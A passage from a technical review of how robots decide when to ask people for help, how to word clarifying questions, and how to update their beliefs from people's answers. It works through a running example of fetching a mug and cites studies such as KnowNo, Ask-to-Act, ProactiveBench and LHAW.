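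Suppose the robot has 400 labelled scenarios and accepts an error rate of 15%. The position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st value of κ is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25. The correct option scored at least 0.25 in 341 of the 400 scenarios.

Now the person asks for the mug, and the model scores four places to fetch it from (leaving out the fifth option for simplicity):

| Option | Score | At or above 0.25? |
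|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.55 | Yes |
| Shelf | 0.30 | Yes |
| Study desk | 0.10 | No |
| Draining board | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "Should I get it from the dishwasher or the shelf?" If the cut-off were 0.35, only the dishwasher would remain and the robot would go there without asking, even though the model gave the dishwasher only 0.55. If the household accepted fewer errors and the cut-off fell to 0.08, the study desk would also be an option.

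The method has to change for tasks with several steps, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of steps as one case and give it the lowest score of any correct step, so that the cut-off covers the entire sequence. In tests in simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reduced the help needed by 10% to 24% compared with other methods.

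### What the guarantee covers

If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the past ones, the remaining options will include the correct one at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds no matter how poor the language model's scores are, so the age of the 2023 models doesn't weaken the guarantee. Poor scores lead to longer lists of options and more questions.

The basic guarantee averages over the choice of past scenarios as well as the new one, so an unlucky sample of past scenarios could give worse results. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter error rate to calculate the cut-off. The target then holds for 99% of the samples of 400 scenarios they might have drawn.

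Even so, the guarantee holds only on average across scenarios, not for this particular mug. It also won't hold in a household that differs from the past scenarios, for example because a new flatmate keeps rearranging the kitchen.

Ren and colleagues turn a guarantee about lists into one about completed tasks by assuming that the person always picks the correct option if it is on the list. This is reasonable in their main example, where a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, because the person knows which one they mean, but it is much less reasonable for the location of the mug. Suppose the robot asks in 40% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option in 20% of those. A guaranteed success rate of 85% could then fall to 85 − 8 = 77%.

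The guarantee also doesn't show that the robot's world model is correct. The language model works from a text list of what the robot has detected, and calibration only checks its choices against the labels. If the people who wrote the labels relied on the same list, and the detector had mistaken another object for a mug, the labels would repeat the mistake and choosing the "mug" would count as a success. The robot can be left with a single option because the others scored too low, even if the mug isn't there.

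The cut-off also does not depend on how serious a mistake would be. A 5% chance that the mug's handle is cracked falls below the cut-off of 0.25, so the robot would lift the mug by the handle without asking, even though the answer was worth 70 seconds. But it would stop to ask about two routes that each scored 0.5, even if they differed by only one second. A robot could use a lower cut-off for actions it cannot reverse, but it would have to calibrate that cut-off on scenarios of the same kind.

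### Learning when to ask

Another approach is to train the robot's policy to choose between looking, asking and acting. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, created the Ask-to-Act task to do this. A simulated robot receives a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to explore to find the cups and work out which one the user wants. At each step, it chooses one of 116 skills, such as going to the kitchen counter or picking up an object, or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size. A language model, given the correct object, answers the questions.

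The researchers trained a small vision-language model with 0.5 billion parameters by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. The reward at each step was

r = r₁(success) + r₂(subgoal reached) + r₃(useful question) − r₄(question over budget) − r₅

where each expression in brackets is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The last term is a small penalty for every step. Another language model, with full information about the scene, worked out in advance which subgoals and questions would help. If the home has four cups on one table, for instance, asking about the colour helps and asking whether the cup is on the table does not.

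| Method | Success in new homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Training on 40,000 example runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and a text description of what it has explored | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and a full description of the home | 96.2% | 94.7% |

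The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o with worked examples suggests that much of the difficulty lay in exploring the home. Rewarding useful questions was also important. The small model never completed the task when it was rewarded only for success, and it succeeded in only 34.9% of runs in new homes when it was rewarded for subgoals but not for questions.

In new homes, the trained robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. When the researchers allowed more questions before penalizing the robot, its success rate rose, but so did the number of unnecessary questions. The robot's skills always worked in the simulation, and the answers came from a model that had access to the correct information, so training did not teach the policy when to doubt a person. The policy also had no action for telling a person anything.

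*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 existing models would ask for help without special training. In one of its seven types of test, blocks hide an object, and the model can name the object, say that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. In others, it can ask for a sharper image or a different camera angle. The researchers removed most of the cases that models could guess from the first image, leaving 7,557 cases.

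The models were right 79.8% of the time on average when they received a clear image from the start. Their accuracy was more than 60 points lower when they had to ask for one. In the test with the blocks, it fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. Hints that a request might help raised the overall average by 8.3 points to 25.8%, but in 16.0% of cases the models kept making requests until the test ended. GPT-5.2 averaged 24.8% without hints. It did well only on one set of ordinary photographs, where it scored 93.6% while making almost no requests. The researchers suspect that the commercial models had seen these images in training.

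Some models asked often but did not seem to recognize when a request would help. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a drawing. One model, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, then chose a request in 49% of cases, up from 37%, apparently because it was avoiding the option to say it did not know.

Reinforcement learning helped here too. The researchers trained two models on two of the seven types of test, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, an equal or smaller reward for a valid request and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7% for LLaVA-NeXT Mistral and from 11.0% to 38.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. There were also gains on the types of test not used in training. Both models still scored far below their accuracy with clear images, 75.1% and 81.2% respectively.

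The reward for a request acts as a confidence threshold in this training, because each case lasts only one turn. A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p for answering, so it should make a request whenever p is below the request reward. With that reward at 0.75, Qwen made 1.2 requests per case. When a request earned as much as a correct answer, answering could never earn more than requesting, and Qwen made 15.1 requests per case and rarely reached a correct answer. LLaVA-NeXT Mistral did not have this problem, and reached its 40.7% with the two rewards equal.

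### The price of asking too much

Even useful questions have drawbacks that success rates don't measure. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify three in *LHAW*: a question interrupts the person, the work stops until they reply, and too many questions reduce their trust. The study, from the company Scale AI, tested software agents, not robots. The researchers created 285 incomplete versions of tasks such as repairing code or using online tools by removing information, and let the agents question a simulated user who knew the original task.

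On 100 tasks that required online tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs, and the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by the same 32 points, from 39% to 71%, but asked in only 73% of its runs and asked fewer questions each time, so its gain per question was more than twice that of GPT-5.2. On the code repairs, the model that asked more often improved more. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

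The researchers also changed what Sonnet's instructions said about the user and measured how much of each task it completed. Without any questions, the average was 39.3%.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
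| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Sonnet therefore adjusted to how disruptive it was told an interruption would be, and the extra questions helped less as their number grew. Going from 124 questions to 186 raised the completion rate by 6.6 points, or about 20 more tasks over 300 runs, which is a third of a task per extra question. Going from 186 to 266 added 2.3 points, or less than a tenth of a task per extra question. If completing a task were worth 60 seconds to the user, each extra question would be worth about 19 seconds in the first group and about 5 in the second, which is as long as it takes to ask about the mug.

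These values are only illustrative, because Pu and colleagues used a simulated user, which doesn't become impatient, and did not measure how much the questions would burden a real person. They used a language model to classify what went wrong in the runs where agents asked questions. It classified GPT-5.2 as asking unnecessarily in 38% of these runs and Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31%. The most common fault was in the questions themselves, usually because an agent had combined several into one.

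## Wording the question and ordering several questions

Some wordings of the robot's question about the mug let the person name a place the robot has not considered, while others mostly prompt them to repeat what they have already said.

### Four ways to ask about the mug

| Question | What the answer can reveal | What the question takes for granted | How it may steer the person |
|---|---|---|---|
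| "Where is the mug?" | Any place, including the study desk | The person knows, and both mean the same mug | Very little |
| "Is it in the dishwasher or on the shelf?" | Which of two places the person believes | It is in one of the two | They may pick the likelier of two wrong answers |
| "Is it on the shelf?" | Whether they believe one particular place | Very little | They may just agree |
| "Did you see it there today?" | What their belief rests on | They think it is on the shelf | They may say yes so as not to seem careless |

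Suppose the robot also considers the study desk and the draining board, and gives the dishwasher, shelf, desk and draining board probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. If the person knows where the mug is, the robot gains 1.54 bits from the open question. It gains 1.41 bits from offering a choice between two places, provided the person feels free to answer "neither", and only 0.88 bits from asking "Is it on the shelf?"

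The open question yields at least as much information as the other two questions about location, because anyone who knows where the mug is can also answer those. But the person may reply "where it always is", which leaves the robot to work out what they mean. The open question also doesn't show that the robot suspects the dishwasher, so the person has no reason to reconsider where they think the mug is.

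The comparison changes when the person may be mistaken. In the simpler case, the robot gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.6 and the shelf 0.4. The person has just asked for the mug "from the shelf", so they will probably say yes to "Is it on the shelf?" wherever it is. If they say yes with probability 0.95 when the mug is on the shelf and 0.85 when it is in the dishwasher, a yes raises the probability of the shelf from 0.40 to only 0.43, and a no lowers it to 0.18. The robot would try the dishwasher first after either answer, so the question does not help it choose.

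The question about evidence does better. Suppose the probability that the person says they saw the mug on the shelf today is 0.7 if it is still there and 0.2 if it is now in the dishwasher. A yes raises the probability that the mug is on the shelf to 0.70, and a no lowers it to 0.20. The robot's average loss falls from 24 seconds to 14.4, so the question saves 9.6 seconds and takes 5.

"Today" is still too vague if the person saw the mug at eight and a flatmate loaded the dishwasher at nine. Asking "When did you last see it, and where?" would let the robot compare the person's sighting with its own.

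### Leading questions

Questions can mislead people as well as fail to inform the robot. "Is your mug still next to the kettle?" implies that the mug was once there, and the person may come to remember it there even if it wasn't.

Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment on this effect. Interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. With human interviewers, the witnesses' recall accuracy was 40% lower than that of people given no misinformation. When NAO, a small humanoid robot, used the same script, the misinformation had no effect.

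Children may be more easily swayed than adults by a robot's suggestions. Susanne Bard, in a radio report for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a test in which robots sometimes suggested wrong answers to extremely easy questions. Adults did not go along with the robots, but 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' suggestions.

These results are somewhat reassuring about adults, but neither experiment involved a robot that needed the answer for a task. Adults also had no reason to rely on a robot for an extremely easy question. Somebody who can't remember where they left a mug may be more willing to accept the robot's suggestion, so it is safer for the robot to ask the open question before mentioning the dishwasher.

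### What people ask when they play the robot

In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) studied the questions people ask in a robot's position. Twenty-two participants each steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft and tried to put six tools where they belonged. They communicated by text chat with one of the experimenters, who acted as their commander.

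The researchers made the tools hard to identify. They invented names such as "sonic optimizer" and included 18 tools of six types, though only six of the tools mattered. Tools of the same type differed in three of six possible features, such as colour, shape and texture. The commander gave ten participants each instruction in turn. The other 12 had to find out for themselves which tools to move and where to put them.

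Half of the participants' messages were *wh-questions* (what, where, which and so on), 15% were yes-or-no questions, 3% were questions that offered a choice of answers, and the rest were statements. Wh-questions made up roughly three-quarters of the questions. Participants asked an average of 1.72 questions to resolve each ambiguity, although the researchers had expected about three. They asked about colour more than any other feature, though only half the tools varied in colour.

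Questions about goals made up 17.8% of the questions from participants who had to work out the task for themselves, compared with 8.5% for those who received instructions. Questions that checked an action, such as whether a tool goes in the locker, made up 9.8% compared with 1.7%. The participants without instructions did not ask significantly more questions overall.

These proportions may not carry over to a kitchen. Gervits and colleagues cite an earlier study of human learning in which 81% of questions were yes-or-no and 13% were wh-questions. They attribute the difference to the tasks and to how familiar people were with them. Someone who has never seen a sonic optimizer can hardly suggest an answer for the commander to confirm, but a robot that knows the kitchen can name two likely places for a mug.

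### A model that chooses the form

Gervits and colleagues used these findings to build a *decision network*, which is a diagram of uncertain facts, possible actions and the usefulness of each action. Here the actions are 12 types of question, nine of them wh-questions and three yes-or-no questions. The program works as follows:

1. It compares every pair of objects and finds the smallest set of properties that tells all of them apart.
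2. It gives each question about an unknown property a utility, and each question about a known property a utility of zero.
3. It asks the question a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(s | e) U(a, s), where s is a possible state of the robot's knowledge and e is the evidence so far.
4. It discards the objects that do not fit the answer, and repeats until one remains.

The utilities can come from how often the participants asked each type of question, or from entropy. With entropy, the utility of a wh-question is the entropy of the property's possible values. For a yes-or-no question about a property φ with values φ₁, φ₂ and so on, it is

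U(yes/no) = Σ P(φᵢ) [−P(φᵢ) log P(φᵢ) − P(not φᵢ) log P(not φᵢ)]

Suppose there are four mugs, two blue, one white and one red. "What colour is it?" scores 1.5 bits. A yes-or-no question about colour scores about 0.91 bits, averaged over the colours the robot might name (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.811 + 0.25 × 0.811). Even the best yes-or-no question, "Is it blue?", scores only 1 bit.

A wh-question about a property always scores at least as high as a yes-or-no question about the same property, so the model asked far fewer yes-or-no questions than people did. The utilities also leave out how hard a question is to answer, and people may have asked yes-or-no questions because a yes or no is easier to give than a description.

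The researchers tested the model with a simulated partner that always answered correctly. They compared the model with a program that chose at random among questions about unknown properties.

| Environment | People | Random choice | Model with utilities from people's questions | Model with utilities from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 1.72 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Random objects that differ in 3 properties | – | 5.09 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
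| Random objects that differ in 7 properties | – | 2.66 | 1.96 | 1.85 |

(Average questions per instruction.)

All the programs eventually found the right object, so the test measured only efficiency. Random choice was a weak competitor, especially when few properties varied, because it could ask about the texture of objects that all had the same texture. The model's first step rules out such questions, which probably explains much of its advantage, since the model was also more efficient in the random environments with utilities taken from the spacecraft, where people's habits were not particularly relevant. On the spacecraft, the model's efficiency closely matched people's, but this does not show that it asked the same questions.

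The commander always knew the right answer, as did the person with two bowls in Ren and colleagues' example, but someone asked where a mug is may not know.

### How people prefer a robot to ask

People may not prefer the most informative question. In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz (2017) asked 30 people online to imagine telling a robot to "pick up the mug" when several mugs of different colours were on a table. The participants then chose between pairs of clarifying questions.

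With two mugs, 70% preferred the robot to list them ("Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?") rather than ask "Which mug would you like?" Only 20% preferred the list with three mugs, and between 7% and 13% preferred it with four to six. In a separate comparison, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" And 93% preferred the ordinary wording to one that began "I have an intention to know if you want me to have a goal".

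Williams and Scheutz drew three recommendations from this:

- If there are exactly two options, name both. Otherwise, ask a yes-or-no question or a general wh-question.
- Show that the robot has understood what the person wants it to do.
- Use wording that suits ordinary conversation.

The evidence for the third recommendation is weak because few people would choose the alternative it was tested against. The first recommendation goes beyond the experiment, which compared lists only with "Which mug would you like?" and not with yes-or-no questions. Participants chose between written sentences for an imagined robot, so the experiment measured which questions people prefer, not how accurately they answer them.

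The second recommendation can cause trouble when the robot is asking about a fact. "Would you like the mug from the dishwasher or the shelf?" shows that the robot has understood the errand, but it asks for a preference, so a person who wrongly believes the mug is on the shelf will repeat "the shelf". "I'll get your mug. Do you know if anyone has put it in the dishwasher?" also shows that the robot has understood, and it asks about the mug's actual location.

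A question that shows the robot has understood a request can also suggest that it is willing to carry the request out. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, argue that current dialogue systems can cause robots to unintentionally miscommunicate their ethical intentions. For example, if somebody tells the robot to throw away a flatmate's mug, "The blue one or the white one?" sounds like agreement to throw away either.

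Williams and Scheutz also built a system that follows their recommendations. It gives each interpretation of a request two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief measures how far the evidence supports the interpretation, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. The robot asks for clarification if the gap between the two is large, which indicates ignorance, or if their average is close to 0.5, which indicates a balance of evidence. In one of their examples, a robot has just left a kitchen with two medical kits when a person asks it to go back for "the medical kit". If the robot has no reason to prefer either kit, both numbers are 0.5 for each kit, so it asks for clarification.

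The system does not ask a clarifying question when a person mentions something missing from its world model. If someone sends the robot to a room at the end of the hall and the model contains no such room, the robot adds a hypothetical one and sets off. Williams and Scheutz reason that the phrase is not ambiguous, because it can only mean the new room. But if the person is wrong and there is no room, the robot's model will contain the same mistake.

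### Helping the person give a useful answer

A person can answer more accurately if they understand what the robot is asking about and what it already knows. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) reviewed earlier systems that asked people for help and found five common features in the systems' questions: the system's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, a predicted answer and a request for feedback. They proposed that some combination of these features makes people's answers most accurate.

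The researchers tested this in two studies. In one, people labelled data about their own activities. In the other, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work. The researchers then compared these answers with what the strangers had reported about themselves, which let them measure accuracy instead of preference, as the mug survey could not.

A version of the mug question with several of these features might be "I'm in the kitchen. I think your blue mug is in the dishwasher, but I'm not sure. Where did you last see it?" The prediction is the riskiest part because it may lead an unsure person to agree, though it also tells them why the robot is asking, which may help them remember that a flatmate cleared the table. The robot could avoid this risk by giving the context first and adding the prediction only after the person has answered.

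The robot should also ask about something the person can find out. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a robot that accompanies visitors to meetings in an office building. CoBot can find good routes through the building but sometimes loses track of its position. It then asks the visitor where it is, because even a visitor who doesn't know the building can read the label on a door.

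CoBot uses WiFi signals to calculate a set of guesses about its position. It can ask when the guesses are too widely spread, or when two of them would lead to different next moves. Like the change-of-plan score, the second rule ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the route. In the robot's formal planning model, the visitor's answer replaces the robot's recorded location. That is reasonable if the visitor has just read a door label, but less so if they are guessing.

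The robot's question about the mug should depend on which room the person is in. If they are in the kitchen, they can check the shelf before answering, so the robot can ask, "Can you see it on the shelf?" A person in the living room has to answer from memory, so the robot should ask when they last saw the mug.

Spoken questions also give people little room to express doubt. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) compared three interfaces for telling a robot where objects might be: one for specifying uncertainty precisely, one for painting a heat map over the scene, and one for ranking possible locations. The ranked list was easier and quicker to use than the precise interface, and the heat map was the least accurate. A ranking gives the robot a second place to look, which a single answer does not, but it does not give probabilities, since "shelf, then desk" could mean 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.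 In speech, the robot could ask for a ranking with "Where would you look first, and where next?"

A robot can also make its uncertainty visible and let people decide whether to help. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes a robot with a peephole that let passers-by see what it was unsure about. The researchers built it to look like a delivery robot, staged situations where it got stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles, and observed and interviewed people at three locations over nine days. They intended the peephole to disrupt and pressure people less than a direct request for help would. This approach suits a busy street with many potential helpers better than a home with one person, who may not notice that the robot has stopped.

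### When the whole of the person's model is unknown

A robot may need to find out what a person believes about its actions, as well as where they think an object is. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) address this case in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*. In their example, a teammate is used to an older robot. The new one can topple over when it turns unless it has lowered its torso and tucked in its arm. The robot tries to find out whether the teammate thinks either precaution is necessary before it moves.

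Each of the two precautions may or may not be in the teammate's model, so there are four candidate models. With n unknown conditions, there are 2ⁿ candidates. The robot tries to identify the teammate's model even if that model is wrong.

A question in this method consists of a starting situation and a goal. The robot might say that it is in room A and ask how the teammate would get it to room B. Each of the four models leads to a different shortest plan:

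| The teammate's plan | What they think moving requires |
|---|---|
| Move | Neither precaution |
| Crouch, move | A lowered torso |
| Tuck, move | A tucked arm |
| Crouch, tuck, move | Both |

One answer reduces four candidate models to one, but only if tucking the arm does not also lower the torso. In the paper's code listing, tucking the arm does lower the torso, which would give the last two models the same shortest plan. The algorithm checks for such overlaps because an action that serves two purposes makes the answer ambiguous.

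The basic method asks about one condition at a time. To ask about the arm, the robot specifies that its torso is already lowered and asks whether the plan "move" would get it to room B. Because the robot has ruled out the torso as a problem, a no means that the teammate thinks the arm must be tucked, and a yes means that they don't.

The robot has to specify the plan in its question. If it asked only whether it could reach room B, a teammate who knew about tucking would say yes under either model, since the robot could tuck its arm first. Similarly, someone who would stop a dishwasher before opening it could say yes to "Can you get a mug out of the dishwasher while it's running?" but not to "Could you just open the door and take it?"

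Each isolating question halves the number of candidate models. Ten unknown conditions give 1,024 candidates, and ten answers reduce these to one. No set of yes-or-no questions can guarantee this with fewer answers, because nine can distinguish at most 512 models. The robot can ask fewer questions only by requesting more than a yes or no, such as a whole plan that depends on two conditions at once.

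In tests on four standard planning problems, this saved very few questions. With four unknown conditions, the robot needed 3.7 or 3.8 questions on average, and with ten it needed 9.3 or 9.4. Roughly half of the questions asked whether a given plan was valid. Increasing the number of objects from 8 to 29 in one problem barely changed the number of questions, because the method asks about general rules for actions rather than individual objects. Preparing the questions for ten conditions took up to 30 seconds, but the robot could do this in advance.

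Nearly one question per unknown is a lot for a person to answer if most of the unknowns don't matter to the task. Grover and colleagues aim to identify the whole model, but a robot fetching a mug needs only the parts that could affect the errand. They also tested the questions on a planning program standing in for the teammate, but real people may find it hard to judge a plan for a hypothetical starting situation.

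### Proposing a plan and learning from objections

In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho and Tran (2022) have the robot propose its plan, and the person objects if the plan does not make sense to them. Each objection reveals part of the person's model. The conversation ends when the person accepts the plan, so the robot does not need to learn their whole model.

A proposal is a pair (π, ε), where π is the robot's best plan and ε is an explanation, meaning a set of facts that the person should add to their model or remove from it. After considering the explanation, the person can respond in one of four ways:

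- They accept the plan.
- They point out that part of the explanation is unnecessary, because their model already agrees with it.
- They say that the plan will not work, and name the step that fails and the condition it lacks.
- They offer a shorter plan.

The robot first presents its plan without an explanation. If the person objects, the robot works out which differences between their models could have caused the objection. There may be several, so it keeps a queue of possible explanations and tries the shortest ones first. It also records which explanations it has tried and which facts the person has called unnecessary.

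Ho and Tran illustrate this with two toy blocks. Block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot plans to lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack B on A. The person's model leaves out some of the conditions for these actions.

| Round | What the robot adds to its plan | The person's response | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation | "Just stack B on A." | They don't think one has to be holding a block to stack it |
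| 2 | Stacking B requires holding it | "Then pick up B and stack it on A." | They don't think a block has to be clear before one picks it up |
| 3 | Picking up B also requires that nothing is on top of it | They accept the plan | Their best plan is now as long as its own |

The robot learned about two false beliefs without asking a direct question. A third difference, about lifting one block off another, remained because it did not affect this plan.

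The researchers tested the method on 12 planning problems, each with six kinds of change to the person's model. The conversations took between one and seven rounds. The number of rounds was not proportional to the number of corrections. The robot explained 41 differences in three rounds in one conversation, but took seven rounds to explain 11 in another. One conversation took 4,124 seconds of computing time, nearly all of it spent planning.

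A second program played the person in these tests. It could calculate the best plan after every correction and name the exact condition that made a step fail. A real person might say only "that seems a long way round", which would leave the robot with many more possible explanations.

The method also lets the robot correct the person's model but doesn't let the person correct the robot's. Suppose the robot proposes to fetch the mug from the dishwasher, and the person objects that it isn't there. The robot's next proposal will include the statement that the mug is in the dishwasher. The person can reject this statement as unnecessary if they already believe it, but none of the four responses lets them say that it is false. Their controller adds the statement to their model and checks the plan again. Ho and Tran assume that the person's model is an approximation of the robot's, so the robot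 never has to consider that the mug might be on the shelf.

### What both methods assume about the answers

Ho and Tran state that the robot and the person are truthful, that communication is perfect, and that both use the same terms for facts and actions. Grover and colleagues assume that the teammate's model is among the candidates and that the teammate gives the shortest plan when asked for one. Their method also discards candidates after a single answer, so every answer must be correct.

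If each answer has an independent 95% chance of correctly reflecting the person's model, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the robot discards the right model and ends up certain of a wrong one. If people tend to agree with the robot, the wording makes this more likely, because many of the questions ask for a yes or no about a plan the robot has suggested.

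The robot's questions may also change the person's model. Once the robot asks about the arm, a teammate who has never thought about it may begin to wonder whether it matters, and answer the next question differently. They might also want to correct their earlier answer, but neither method lets them retract it.

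## Updating the robot's world model from the answer

In Ho and Tran's system, only the robot could correct the other's model. A question about the mug is useful only if the answer can change the robot's world model. The robot can replace the stored fact with the person's answer, or it can treat the answer as evidence that may be wrong and adjust its belief accordingly.

### Overwriting a fact

Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, describe a robot that runs errands in an office building and asks questions until it understands the request. It divides a request into five roles: the action, the object, the recipient, the place to take the object from and the place to take it to. For each role r, it stores a probability B(r, a) for every value a that could fill the role. After each thing the person says,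 it computes

B(r, a) ← (1 − ρ) B(r, a) + ρ Bₓ(r, a)

where Bₓ is what the latest words suggest on their own and ρ is the weight they receive. An ordinary answer has a weight of 0.5. If the person says yes to a question such as "You want me to move the jar from the lounge?", the weight is 1 and the confirmed values receive all the probability. If the person says no, Bₓ gives the denied value zero and divides the probability equally among the others. The conversation ends once the person has confirmed every role.

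The paper does not make clear which weight applies to a no, and the choice matters. Suppose the robot asks whether to take the mug from the dishwasher:

| | Dishwasher | Shelf | Study desk | Draining board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, with ρ = 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
| No, with ρ = 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
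| No, by Bayes' rule with a fully reliable answer | 0 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |

If the robot puts a weight of 0.5 on the person's answer, the dishwasher keeps half its probability even though the person has ruled it out. With a weight of 1, the robot loses its earlier estimate that the shelf was six times as likely as the draining board. Bayes' rule rules out the dishwasher and keeps the relative probabilities of the other locations.

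In Thomason and colleagues' system, the robot's belief is about the requested task, not the state of the world, so overwriting it with the person's answer is much safer. People are usually the best authority on what they want, and the researchers explicitly assume that the user is cooperative and truthful. But a yes to "You want me to take the mug from the shelf?" confirms only what the person asked for, and the mug may actually be in the dishwasher.

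The researchers tested the robot's software with paid online workers, who gave it commands in a simple simulation of the building. After the software had learned from earlier conversations, workers rated it more usable for all three kinds of errand (3.76 instead of 3.09 out of 7 for navigation, for example). The number of questions it asked did not change significantly. Only 9.5% of workers correctly specified the hardest errand, moving an object between rooms, and those who did had to answer about 20 questions. All versions of the software used the same rule for updating beliefs, so the comparison measures the benefit of learning new words and gives little evidence about the rule.

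Other systems overwrite beliefs about the environment itself. CoBot replaces its recorded position with the one a visitor gives, and GOMA's merge operation overwrites one party's belief with the other's.

### Treating the answer as evidence

Suppose the robot asks where the mug is, and the person glances around the kitchen before answering. They name the right place 90% of the time, whichever place that is. By Bayes' rule,

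P(dishwasher | "dishwasher") = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931

P(shelf | "shelf") = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.857

The robot will hear "dishwasher" with probability 0.58 and "shelf" with probability 0.42. Either way, it should search the place the person named, and it will be wrong 10% of the time overall. Its expected loss therefore falls from 24 seconds to 0.1 × 60 = 6 seconds, so the answer saves 18 seconds on average, or 13 after subtracting the 5 seconds it takes to ask.

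On this one errand, a robot that overwrites its belief also goes wherever the person says, so it loses the same 6 seconds on average. The difference appears when more evidence arrives. Suppose the person says "shelf", and the robot then looks at the shelf with a camera that is right 95% of the time and sees no mug.

| How the robot treats "shelf" | Probability of the shelf after the answer | After the camera sees no mug there |
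|---|---|---|
| As an answer that is right 90% of the time | 0.857 | 0.24 |
| As an answer that is right 99% of the time | 0.985 | 0.78 |
| As a certain fact | 1 | 1 |

Only the first robot goes to the dishwasher. The third assigns the dishwasher a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

The same problem affects places the robot has never considered. If it gives the study desk zero probability, the answer "it's on the study desk" can't raise it, so the robot should reserve a little probability for places it has not thought of. Suppose it gives the desk 0.02, and the person says "study desk" 90% of the time when the mug is there. If the person also says it by mistake 5% of the time when the mug is elsewhere, the answer raises the desk's probability to only 0.27. But people rarely name a study desk by mistake. If they do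 so 1% of the time, the answer raises the probability to 0.65. An unexpected answer can therefore be strong evidence, provided the robot has a realistic estimate of how often people make such mistakes.

### People as sensors

Roboticists have used this kind of update for about two decades, mostly to find things outdoors. In *Adaptive human sensor model in sensor networks* (Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues, 2005), human operators submit observations to a network of robots, which converts them into probabilities. *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion*, Kaupp's 2008 doctoral thesis, develops the idea with a "human sensor model", which plays the same role for a person as an error model does for a camera. In one demonstration, a ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and two operators built a shared description of a natural environment. In another, a robot asked its operator for help with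 navigation only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighed the interruption. A user study found that this second system gave better performance, lower workload and better usability than ordinary remote control.

People usually describe positions in words, while robots store them as coordinates. Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, connect the two with the softmax function. For a position x, it gives the probability that a person would choose phrase j from a fixed list:

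P(phrase j | x) = exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) / Σ exp(wₕ · x + bₕ)

The sum runs over all the phrases h, and the numbers w and b determine where each phrase applies. Suppose people say "by the sink" for 80% of mugs half a metre from it and 10% of mugs two metres away. When the robot hears the phrase, it multiplies the odds of the nearer position over the farther one by 8, without having to decide exactly where "by" ends.

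The area a phrase describes also depends on the surroundings. Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, trained a neural network to estimate this area from a map. They asked 56 online workers whether phrases such as "near" and "in front of" described marked locations. For a building with several entrances, the network learned to give "in front of the building" a high probability at each one. On maps not used in training, it predicted people's judgements about as well as rules written by experts.

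The researchers then had a person help a simulated robot find a suspicious bag. The robot updates its belief in three steps:

1. It predicts how the target may have moved since the last update.
2. It multiplies the probability of each position by the likelihood of its latest camera reading, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
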